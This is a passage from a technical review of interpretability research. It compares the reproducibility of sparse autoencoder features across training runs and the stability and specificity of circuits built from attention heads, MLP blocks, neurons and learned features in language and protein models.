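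Unstable features also matter less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed a random set of stable features, then a random set of unstable ones four times as large. They removed more unstable features because these are active on fewer tokens (0.18%, compared with 0.44% for stable features), and the larger number more than made up for the difference. Removing the unstable features still barely reduced the explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. When the researchers fed the reconstruction back into GPT-2, next-token predictions got only modestly worse. Removing the smaller set of stable features harmed both measures much more.

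Automatic descriptions of the two groups also differ. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words starting with "Tor", and a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. These are averages, though, and a rarely active feature has little effect on average loss even if it is important on the few inputs where it is active.

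### Two sets of arrows on one sheet of paper

Although individual unstable features rarely recur, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the region of activation space they span does. Arrows on a sheet of paper show how this can happen. If three arrows of equal length start at the centre and point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, any point on the sheet can be reached by moving some distance along one arrow and then some distance along another. Three arrows pointing to 2, 6 and 10 o'clock also reach every point. But each arrow in the second set is 60 degrees from the nearest arrows in the first, which is a cosine of 0.5, so no arrows would match at a threshold of 0.7 even though both sets span the same plane.

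The set an SAE learns depends on the activations. If they always lie along 12, 4 or 8 o'clock, the first set can represent each activation with one arrow. The second set needs two, because reaching the tip of the 12 o'clock arrow, for example, means going along both the 10 and 2 o'clock arrows. Training for sparsity should then favour the first set. If the activations point in all directions, neither set has an advantage, and the SAE's starting weights determine which set it learns.

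Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and SAEs recovered them almost perfectly from every seed. The other 20 lay in one plane, and the features SAEs learned for them reappeared only about 25% of the time. The mechanism can therefore produce instability, but the experiment does not prove that it is the main cause in GPT-2.

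In GPT-2 the shared region is also much larger than a plane. Measured by effective rank, the unstable features fill the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and the stable features about 620. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features described another SAE's unstable features nearly as well as its own. Some of that agreement is unavoidable, because even a random 500-dimensional subspace captures 65% of a vector's squared length on average. The subspace is a more stable unit than the feature but a coarser one, and an analyst learns very little about what a feature represents from knowing that it lies somewhere in 450 dimensions.

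### A dictionary pooled from many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues also used the 96 SAEs to build a more stable dictionary of the same size. They pooled the features of several SAEs, dropped near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining feature recurred. They then initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most reproducible features and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. Its explained variance was almost the same as that of an ordinary SAE. Accuracy rose slightly, from 0.656 to 0.673 for identifying a concept from a single feature and from 0.818 to 0.850 for automatic descriptions. The new SAE did slightly worse on two tests of whether removing features changes only the intended concept.

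This is direct evidence that an analyst can gain stability without switching to larger units. However, the method leaves out unstable features, including any rare but interesting ones, and requires training several SAEs first. During the brief final training, some features drifted towards directions that recur less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

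### Atomic features and the return of the parent

A more optimistic account of large dictionaries comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They suppose that a model represents each text x as a sum of fixed directions:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each aᵢ, called an atom, is the direction for one concept, and zᵢ(x) is how strongly that concept is present in x. For any x, all but K of the zᵢ(x) are zero. Peng and colleagues prove that if the texts contain enough different combinations of concepts, no other dictionary can describe them exactly with fewer active features. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active features on some texts. Under these assumptions, the model has one best set of units.

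Real SAEs are too small to contain every atom. Peng and colleagues prove that an SAE with the right number of active features will still recover the most common atoms, and that the list grows as the dictionary does. They derive three predictions:

1. Many features of a small SAE have matches in every larger SAE.
2. SAEs trained on different texts share features for concepts that are common in both.
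3. A large enough SAE has features for a broad concept and for the narrower concepts within it.

The tests used two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while principal components, a standard alternative, shared at most 15%.

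The third prediction seems to conflict with feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. To explain splitting, Peng and colleagues suppose that a model has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat", and that every pet in the data is a dog or a cat.

| Features available | What the SAE learns | Is one feature active for every pet? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly "pet", with a little "dog" and "cat" | Yes |
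| 2 | "Pet" plus "dog", and "pet" plus "cat" | No |
| 3 | "Pet", "dog" and "cat" | Yes |

The broad feature should therefore disappear in a medium-sized autoencoder and return in a larger one. Peng and colleagues found this pattern in features for the first letters of words. With 512 features, one feature caught 88% to 100% of the words beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048, the closest equivalent still caught every "ah" word but only 24% to 39% of the others, which now had their own features. With 131,072, a single feature again caught 93% to 100%.

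However, the largest SAE could also use 128 features at a time, while the one with 2,048 features could use only 32. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They acknowledge that too tight a limit on active features may be the main cause of splitting. An SAE that can use only one feature for a dog does better with "pet plus dog" than with either one alone. The same limit could also explain some of the combined features that Leask and colleagues found in large dictionaries.

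For two SAEs of the same size with different seeds, Peng and colleagues report these results on the Gemini embedding model:

| Dictionary size | Features active at a time | Share matched | Number matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 470 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 3,564 |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 17,856 |

This decline is consistent with the theory, because the guarantee covers only common atoms and a large dictionary contains many rare ones. But the guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of atoms covered grows with the square root of the dictionary size. For 32,768 features, that is about 181 times an unknown constant. The evidence for atomic features is therefore mostly experimental, and Peng and colleagues have not yet repeated the experiments on residual streams, which most SAE research studies.

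### Dictionary size against other settings

The decline in the last table is weaker evidence for coarser dictionaries than it appears, because the number of active features, usually called k, also doubled in the final row. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising k from 32 to 64 in a dictionary of fixed size lowered the stable share from 61.9% to 52.2%. If k had a similar effect here, it would explain about 10 of the 32 points lost between the second and third rows, and dictionary size would explain most of the rest.

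Paulo and Belrose varied only dictionary size on Pythia-160M and also found that larger dictionaries overlapped less across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues ran more comparisons and got mixed results. They trained dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 features on three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the stable share fell in seven of the nine cases, but the unstable share rose in only five. At layer 4 of Pythia the stable share rose from 42% to 63%, while at layer 7 it fell from 51% to 32%. Smaller dictionaries tend to be more stable, but the tendency is too weak to rely on for a particular layer.

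The way an SAE enforces sparsity can matter more than its size. All the SAEs in this comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues have 16,384 features and use layer 7 of GPT-2:

| How the SAE limits active features | Average number active | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activation | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Penalty on total activation | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
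| Fixed number (TopK) | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Fixed number (TopK) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Learned threshold (JumpReLU) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

With about 60 features active, the older penalty method is far more stable than TopK but explains 6 points less of the variance. In the second and third rows, the two methods explain nearly the same amount of variance, and the penalty method is still more stable, but it uses almost three times as many features per token. An analyst using it would therefore get more reproducible explanations but have to read longer ones.

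### Crowded neighbours

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of feature stability measurable from a single SAE. They trained three SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M at each of three values of k, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other SAEs with the same k. The stable share was 64% with k at 64, 56% at 128 and 3.4% at 256. At 256, 69% of the features never activated, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

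The best single predictor of whether a feature was stable was crowding, which is its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be more stable, since every SAE would have to find a direction that nothing else could replace. The corresponding figure was 61% for how often a feature activates and 87% for a combination of six such measurements. The combined predictor worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, and somewhat less well on GPT-2 after an adjustment for the different scale of its measurements.

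Lim and colleagues tested whether crowded features match by accident, merely because they have more neighbours, by comparing when the matched features activate. The median correlation between a stable feature and its match was 0.90, while for the second-closest direction it was at most 0.03. Agreement was highest among the most crowded features. They also randomly rotated one of the dictionaries, which preserves its crowding but destroys any real correspondence, and no pair passed the 0.7 threshold.

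These results are evidence against the idea that stable features match arbitrary directions in a shared subspace. They do not contradict Gerasimov and colleagues' account of unstable features, because the correlation test covers only features that had a match. The three arrows on each sheet of paper are as far apart as three arrows can be, so unstable features need not be crowded.

### More training data

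An SAE may need much less data to reconstruct activations well than to learn stable features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only slightly worse than the reference with 5 million tokens and very close to it with 25 million. But for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2.2% of features met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule with 5 million tokens, 16.9% with 25 million and 28.9% with 50 million. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same features.

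Ghosh and colleagues also report a looser measure, the share of features for which the encoder and decoder pairings agree on a partner, however dissimilar the two features are. This share was already 66.6% with 5 million tokens. They interpret it as a sign that recognisable counterparts emerge early, but some of the agreement could instead be left over from the SAEs' initial weights. In two of the three example pairs they print, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries, including a pair with little similarity in direction. This would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, SAEs trained from independent seeds might agree less.

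The seed studies have a related weakness in that they measure only the effect of the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained all their SAEs on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues expect that the shared order made their SAEs easier to match.

### How far the matching rule drives the figures

Pairing features one-to-one gives nearly the same results as simply taking the closest direction, according to tests by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues. Other parts of the matching rule matter a great deal. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which tests one of several training methods meant to raise consistency, reports the average best cosine, the share of features above 0.7, and results under the strict rule that also requires the encoder to agree.

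A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so about half of each direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other. A feature's decoder direction also doesn't show when the feature is active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that comparing directions and comparing activations can give opposite results. Suppose two SAEs each have one feature for red cars and one for red flowers, and all four add the same "red" direction. The car feature of one SAE and the flower feature of the other have a cosine of 1 but are never active together. Two features that are always active together can also have perpendicular directions.

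The most demanding test is whether removing either of two matched features changes the model's output in the same way. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran this test on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match in an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches.

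| SAEs compared | Looser rule | Result | Stricter rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Average chance of a match in another SAE | 75% | Match in at least 95% of other SAEs | 45–52% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 50 million tokens (Ghosh and colleagues) | Encoder and decoder agree on the partner | 83% | Both cosines also above 0.7 | 29% |
| DINOv2, layer 6 (Li) | Both cosines above 0.7 | 20% | Removal has nearly the same effect | 12% |
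| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features (Li) | Both cosines above 0.7 | 79% | Removal has nearly the same effect | 70% |

At layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs that met the usual threshold failed the removal test. Li could predict the outcome for nearly all pairs from their directions, but only by requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.96. It is unclear whether such a high threshold is also needed for language models. The 30% for Llama and the 75% for GPT-2 are not comparable, because the studies used different rules, models and dictionary sizes. Comparisons within a study are safer. Gerasimov and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed all the percentages but left the ranking of SAE types much the same.

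### What a smaller dictionary leaves out

Reconstruction error is one measure of the information lost by using a smaller dictionary. Among the SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, the one with the smallest dictionary had more than twice the reconstruction error of the one with the largest. A smaller dictionary is also less specific about what it does capture, since picking out one feature from 512 provides 9 bits of information, while picking out one from 32,768 provides 15.

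Reconstruction error probably understates the loss, because it gives little weight to features that are rarely or weakly active. Suvorikova and colleagues grouped the features of SAEs for three small language models by their share of the total squared activation. The strongest features, which made up half the total, accounted for 16% to 29% of the disagreement between seeds, while the weakest, which made up a tenth, accounted for 28% to 40%. A small dictionary that drops the weak features would therefore look more stable and reconstruct the activations almost as well, but it could not represent the rare concepts some of those features stand for.

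A larger dictionary can contain more reproducible features even when they make up a smaller share of the total. In the Gemini SAEs, the share of features with a match in a second run fell from 91.8% to 54.5% between the smallest and largest sizes tested, but the number with a match rose from 470 to 17,856. Li's results show a smaller gain. At layer 11 of DINOv2, 70% of sampled pairs passed the removal test with 3,072 features and 41% with 6,144, which implies roughly 2,150 and 2,500 reproducible features. An analyst can separate these features from the rest by training a second SAE and keeping only the features that match.

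## Circuits of heads compared with circuits of neurons

Heads, MLP blocks and neurons allow a cleaner test of granularity than learned features do, because the architecture fixes how many of each a model has. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares circuits made of components with circuits made of neurons on the same models and prompts. It also measures specificity, which is how much more a circuit matters for its own task than for others, so it covers both the benefits and the drawbacks of larger units.

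### From single examples to a task circuit

Li and Subramani studied five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. Each task had 1,000 examples for finding the circuit and 200 for testing it. The procedure has three steps:

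1. For each example, score every unit by how much the right answer's log-probability would change if the unit took its activation from a corrupted prompt.
2. Keep the top 10% of units. These form the circuit for that example.
3. Put a unit in the task circuit if it appears in at least half of the 1,000 example circuits. This minimum share is the consensus threshold.

Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit. Suppose three examples have the circuits {A, B}, {A, B} and {A, C}. With a threshold of one half, the task circuit contains the units that appear in at least half of these circuits, which are A and B. It includes all of the first two circuits and half of the third, so reuse is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 83%. If no two examples shared a unit, no unit would reach the threshold and reuse would be zero.

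The specificity gap comes from removing circuits and measuring accuracy:

gap for task A = (drop on A without A's circuit) − (average drop on A without another task's circuit)

If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 80 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 30 on average, the gap is 50 points. A gap of zero means that removing the addition circuit hurts addition no more than removing a circuit for another task, such as science questions, does on average.

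A third measure, necessity, is how much more accuracy the model loses when the circuit is removed than when a random set with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks is removed. It is expressed as a share of the model's original accuracy.

### Stable components, specific neurons

Li and Subramani scored the units with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG is a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupt and clean prompts. RelP changes how the gradient passes back through the model, for example by treating attention patterns as constants.

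| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Neurons, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 29.4 | 5.4 | 26.8 |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

With both methods, components are far more stable across examples, while neurons are far more specific. The gap in reuse remains at stricter thresholds. Under EAP-IG, average component reuse is still 38.5% when a component must appear in all 1,000 example circuits, while neuron reuse is already close to zero at a threshold of 85%. The specificity results also hold when Li and Subramani replace activations with their average instead of zero.

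Component reuse may fall as a model trains. In OLMo-2-1B, a smaller model with public checkpoints, reuse at a 95% threshold was 44% to 67% early in training, depending on the task, and 0% to 26% from about a tenth of the way through the main training run onward. These tasks all have short answers, and Li and Subramani warn that longer tasks or larger models could behave differently.

### Circuits that contain nearly every MLP block

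Much of the components' stability comes from MLP blocks, which are very large. A block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so its total effect will usually exceed that of a single head. The model has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, and its addition circuit under EAP-IG consists of 24 blocks and no heads. An analyst learns only which two blocks are missing, out of 325 possible pairs. Any two circuits of 24 blocks share at least 22, so their overlap is at least about 0.85 whatever the tasks are.

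In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks and about as many heads. Removing every MLP block would probably ruin a language model's performance on any task, and that alone would push the specificity gap towards zero. Including every block also weakens the necessity result, because no blocks are left to form a matching random set. RelP's circuits usually contain fewer blocks, but removing those circuits did little more damage than removing random components.

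These results may therefore be due more to keeping the top 10% of components than to components in general. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%, the addition circuit was specific in most models. RelP's component circuits had gaps of about 13 points in the two Gemma models and roughly zero in the other three.

Li and Subramani also split each pair of component circuits into shared components and those exclusive to one circuit, using only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception, because removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

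Neuron circuits also take up a smaller share of the model than component circuits. Because so few neurons recur, the average neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains 2,242 of 239,616 neurons, about 1%, while a component circuit contains about 10% of the components. Removing a smaller share of the model may do less damage to other tasks, whatever the size of the units. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10%, the specificity gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 under RelP. Those gaps are still much larger than those for component circuits, so the share removed probably explains only part of the difference.

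In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three heads belong to all six EAP-IG task circuits. One of the heads sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Another sends 74% to the body of the prompt and tends to pick out whatever the task is about, such as the digits in addition or the names in indirect object identification. Li and Subramani take this as preliminary evidence that the shared components are general-purpose, and suggest that sharing them across tasks may help models to generalise.

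General-purpose components make it harder to interpret overlap between tasks. Earlier researchers found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for indirect object identification also served a task about coloured objects, and they inferred a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, so shared components alone are weak evidence of a shared algorithm.

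### Why the neurons differ between examples

Low reuse does not prove that the neuron circuits are wrong, because the examples of a task differ in content as well as wording. A science question about magnets presumably requires different knowledge from one about digestion, so a faithful neuron-level explanation should differ between the two.

The clearest evidence for this comes from learned features. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B using public SAEs with about 16,000 features for each of its 26 layers. On indirect object identification, they removed the 256 features that appeared in at least half of the example circuits, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead removed each example's own top features, the right name became at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select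 the name vary between examples. The second test removed at least four times as many features, which may account for some of its larger effect. Even so, the first test shows that a consensus circuit can leave out the units that produce the answer.

On average, circuits of learned features behaved much like circuits of neurons:

| Unit in Gemma 2 2B | Reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of original accuracy |
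|---|---|---|
| Component | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neuron | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Learned feature | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Features were reused more than neurons mostly because of addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The feature circuits were also about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, averaging 226 units, so an analyst would have much less to read for about the same specificity. SAEs with four times as many features gave the same reuse on two of the three tasks and slightly less on addition.

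The SAEs left 6% to 53% of the variance in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani added the unexplained part back unchanged, so removing features did not remove any computation that the SAEs missed. They call the feature results preliminary because only one of their five models had suitable public SAEs.

### Changing the attribution method

Component circuits are much less stable when the scoring method changes. For the same task, EAP-IG and RelP circuits overlap by only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons, whereas EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56 on average. The choice of method therefore affects a component circuit more than the choice of task does. For neurons, the overlap between methods is slightly higher than the average overlap between tasks, which is at most 0.12 in any model.

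The higher raw overlap for components is also mostly due to chance. If the circuits are about equal in size, the chance-corrected consistency index is roughly 0.30 for components and 0.27 for neurons. Using larger units makes circuits much more consistent across examples, but hardly more consistent across attribution methods.

### Repeated segments in proteins

Neurons look more stable when the analyst chooses them after averaging over many examples. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and many contain two copies of the same segment, sometimes with small differences. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, predict a hidden amino acid in one copy from the other copy.

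They drew five samples of proteins, each with its own random seed, and left the model unchanged. For each sample, they averaged attribution scores over 500 sequences and built a component circuit with a faithfulness of about 0.85. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons within that circuit's MLP blocks, aiming for a faithfulness of about 0.80. The table shows how many of the units found in any of the five circuits were in at least four.

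| Unit | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 149 of 180 (83%) | 102 of 124 (82%) |
| MLP block | 45 of 47 (96%) | 32 of 35 (91%) |
| Neuron | 3,394 of 9,461 (36%) | 3,510 of 19,233 (18%) |

The result for MLP blocks means little, because a typical ESM-3 circuit contains 46 of the model's 48 blocks, and random circuits of that size would overlap just as much. The results for heads and neurons are far above chance. If the five circuits were random, only about two heads and one neuron would appear in at least four of them.

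The percentages exaggerate the instability of neurons, because a neuron that appears in a single circuit counts toward the total. The 3,394 consistent neurons make up roughly half to two thirds of a typical ESM-3 circuit, while the consistent heads make up at least three quarters. Neurons are still less stable than heads, but the difference is much smaller than in Li and Subramani's results. Averaging over 500 sequences probably explains much of the smaller difference, since a neuron that matters for only a few proteins rarely gets a high average score. The protein task is also narrower than a set of science questions.

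Pomerants and colleagues also changed how they corrupted the sequences, shuffling one copy of the segment instead of replacing its amino acids with similar ones. The new circuits contained 83% of the original neurons. This figure may make the method look slightly more stable than it is, because shuffling produces larger circuits, which are more likely to contain any given neuron.

Analyzing individual neurons in ESM-3 showed details that a circuit of whole MLP blocks could not. The block-level circuit included 46 of the 48 blocks, but about 3% of the neurons in each block were enough to preserve most of the circuit's faithfulness. Many of these neurons responded to one amino acid, or to a group of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution.

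The heads were stable and informative. Of the 149 consistent heads in ESM-3, 99 mainly attended to positions a fixed distance away, and 43 favoured particular amino acids. The other seven attended to the matching position in the other copy of the segment. Treating heads and MLP blocks as a single level of granularity can therefore be misleading. A head is small enough to have a recognisable role, whereas a list of nearly all the MLP blocks gives very little information.

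### Fewer neurons, but not a closer match

The tests so far concern stability and specificity, and leave open whether finer circuits are more faithful. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that chooses blocks, heads and neurons together. It gives each unit a mask m between 0 and 1, which mixes the unit's activations from a clean and a corrupt prompt:

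h = m · h_clean + (1 − m) · h_corrupt

Training adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the full model's, favour the right answer by a clear margin, and turn off as many units as possible. Turning off an MLP block also turns off all its neurons.

These are the results for indirect object identification on GPT-2 small. KL divergence measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the full model's, and is zero if they are identical. Edge Pruning is an earlier method that learns masks for edges between components.

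| Method | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | Neurons removed | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 19% | 0% | 0% | 2.447 | 0% |
| Edge Pruning | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0.169 | 95.2% |
| Multi-granular pruning | 76% | 50% | 74% | 0.466 | 95.8% |

The finer method removed about 27,000 of the model's 36,864 neurons and remained as accurate as Edge Pruning. Most of the neurons in a coarse circuit are therefore unnecessary for choosing the right name. But the finer circuit's KL divergence from the full model was almost three times that of Edge Pruning's circuit. Edge Pruning was also closer to the full model on the other two tasks Haider and colleagues tested, although on one the difference was tiny.

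This does not show that finer units are inherently less faithful. The finer circuit keeps fewer heads and neurons, and smaller circuits usually reproduce the model's output less well. Rewarding a clear margin for the right answer may also make the circuit more confident in that answer than the original model is, and therefore less faithful. A fair test would compare fine and coarse circuits that keep the same share of the model.

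The zeros in the table also need careful interpretation, because Edge Pruning does not try to remove single neurons, and Haider and colleagues count a component as removed only if it has no remaining connections. An edge circuit can therefore keep every MLP block while dropping most of the connections between them. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that such counts are only a proxy.

The meaning of "neuron" also varies. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that offers two definitions. By default, a neuron in an MLP block is one of the numbers that the block reads from or writes to the residual stream, and GPT-2 small has 768 of these per block. The alternative, which is the usual meaning, is one of the block's 3,072 hidden units. Haider and colleagues, who report the two separately,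 removed 60% of the output numbers and 74% of the hidden units. Neuron counts from different tools may therefore not be comparable.

Haider and colleagues ran their method on Llama 3.2 1B with five seeds for the masks. They report that accuracy, the choice of heads and the share of units removed in each layer were all highly consistent across seeds. The consistent share of units removed does not show that the same neurons survived, because two runs could each keep 20% of a layer's neurons without having any in common.

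### Retraining the model

These comparisons leave the model unchanged. Bali and colleagues instead retrained their 8-layer and 12-layer designs, and found that the least stable layer of heads was usually 40% to 80% of the way through the model. The difference between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Longer prompts lowered the similarity between matched heads.

Heads in the middle layers also resembled the other heads in their own layer the least. This makes the high scores in other layers harder to interpret, because if the heads in an early layer are near-duplicates, each will have a close match in a retrained copy even if no particular head has reappeared. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly, so the middle-layer heads had not simply moved to another layer.

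Instability matters more in heads that strongly affect the model's predictions. When Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time, the unstable ones tended to affect predictions more in deeper layers than in earlier ones, though the correlations were small and noisy.

Whether an explanation survives retraining depends on training choices as well as the size of the unit. Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with and without weight decay, a common setting that keeps weights small. In the 8-layer and 12-layer models, weight decay clearly made heads more stable and barely changed how well the models predicted text. In all 18 designs with at least four layers, the layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, although the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.96.

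Weight decay made little difference to the residual stream, which was more similar across copies than the heads that write to it, at least by a measure that ignores rotations. This fits the idea that the outputs of different sets of heads can add up to similar totals.

A head can also reappear at the same point in training but in a different place in the model. Heads that attend to the preceding token do this in retrained Pythia models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* reports this result and lists five ways circuits in two models might correspond: what they do, where they are, when they form during training, how they connect to other parts, and which region of weight space they occupy. The paper tests position and timing, using nine seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

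For each model, the study tracked the highest share of attention that any head gave to the preceding token. The curves of this share over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained with different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed such heads slightly earlier. Even in the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. The same paper cites Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that several other circuits also develop on similar schedules across Pythia models of different sizes.

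Some of the consistency in timing comes from the choice of measure. Taking the highest score across all heads in the model discards the head's position, so the stable finding is only that some head attends to the preceding token by a certain step. The study measured attention patterns but did not test whether the heads affect the model's predictions.

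## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Two analysts who find different circuits for the same behaviour may not disagree. It matters little which circuit they report if either could do the other's job, but if the circuits do different things, at least one analyst has probably misdescribed the model. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits changed greatly between examples, but low overlap alone cannot distinguish these two cases. Two studies from 2026 tried to distinguish the cases and reached opposite conclusions.

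### One copying task, 75 circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and the model had to predict the target next. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in Pythia's training text. A fifth condition mixed the bands. With three samples of prompts per condition and five Pythia models, this produced 75 circuits.

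The researchers used ACDC, an automated method that patches a model's edges one at a time and deletes those that barely affect the output.

The circuits seemed to specialise. In all five models, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands (0.385 against 0.366 in the largest model). In the four larger models, circuits for rare words also contained more edges than circuits for common ones.

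To find out whether these differences mattered, the researchers took the core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. They added the edges found in only one condition, then measured how much accuracy rose in that condition and in the other four:

transfer efficiency = average gain in the other conditions / gain in the edges' own condition

The score would be about 0 if the added edges helped only with rare words and 1 if they helped equally with all words. It was 0.81 in the smallest model and 0.93 to 0.97 in the others. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 points in their own condition and 73 points elsewhere, while the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. In a smaller test on subject-verb agreement, scores were 0.94 to 0.99.

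Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialisation. About 90% of the condition-specific edges appeared in only one of their condition's three samples, so they were mostly noise from the search. The core was much more stable and contained most of the known copying mechanism, in which some heads attend to the preceding word and others find the earlier passage and copy what came next. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attended from the end of the prompt to the answer were in the core. An analyst could therefore have described the same algorithm from any of these circuits, even though their full lists of edges differed.

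The researchers also built a task with two known mechanisms, because a test that never detects a difference would give the same result. A token at the start of the prompt determined whether a small transformer should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of the ten models they trained, ablation confirmed that attention heads did the copying and MLP blocks handled the table. In these six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from circuit size alone. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06. The procedure can therefore detect mechanisms that differ this much, but differences inside a real language model could be much subtler.

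### Same answers, possibly different routes

Transfer shows that circuits can do the same job, but they might do it in different ways. Suppose a model has two copying routes, one through heads A and B and another through heads C and D, each able to copy any word on its own. ACDC might keep the first route when the prompts contain rare words and the second when they contain common ones. Each circuit would transfer perfectly, but disabling A and B would leave the route through C and D intact.

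Bayat Makou and colleagues accept that their results are consistent both with this possibility and with a single mechanism that many sets of edges can capture. Telling the two apart would require removing several circuits in a targeted way. They have good evidence that word frequency does not determine how the model copies, but weaker evidence for the "one mechanism" in their title.

They also replaced the residual stream at the end of one prompt with that from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. In two of these models, however, the swap worked best at the final layer, where the stream probably already contains the answer. This suggests that the models store their answers in the same format for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence about how they find those answers.

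### Credit for edges that the circuit left out

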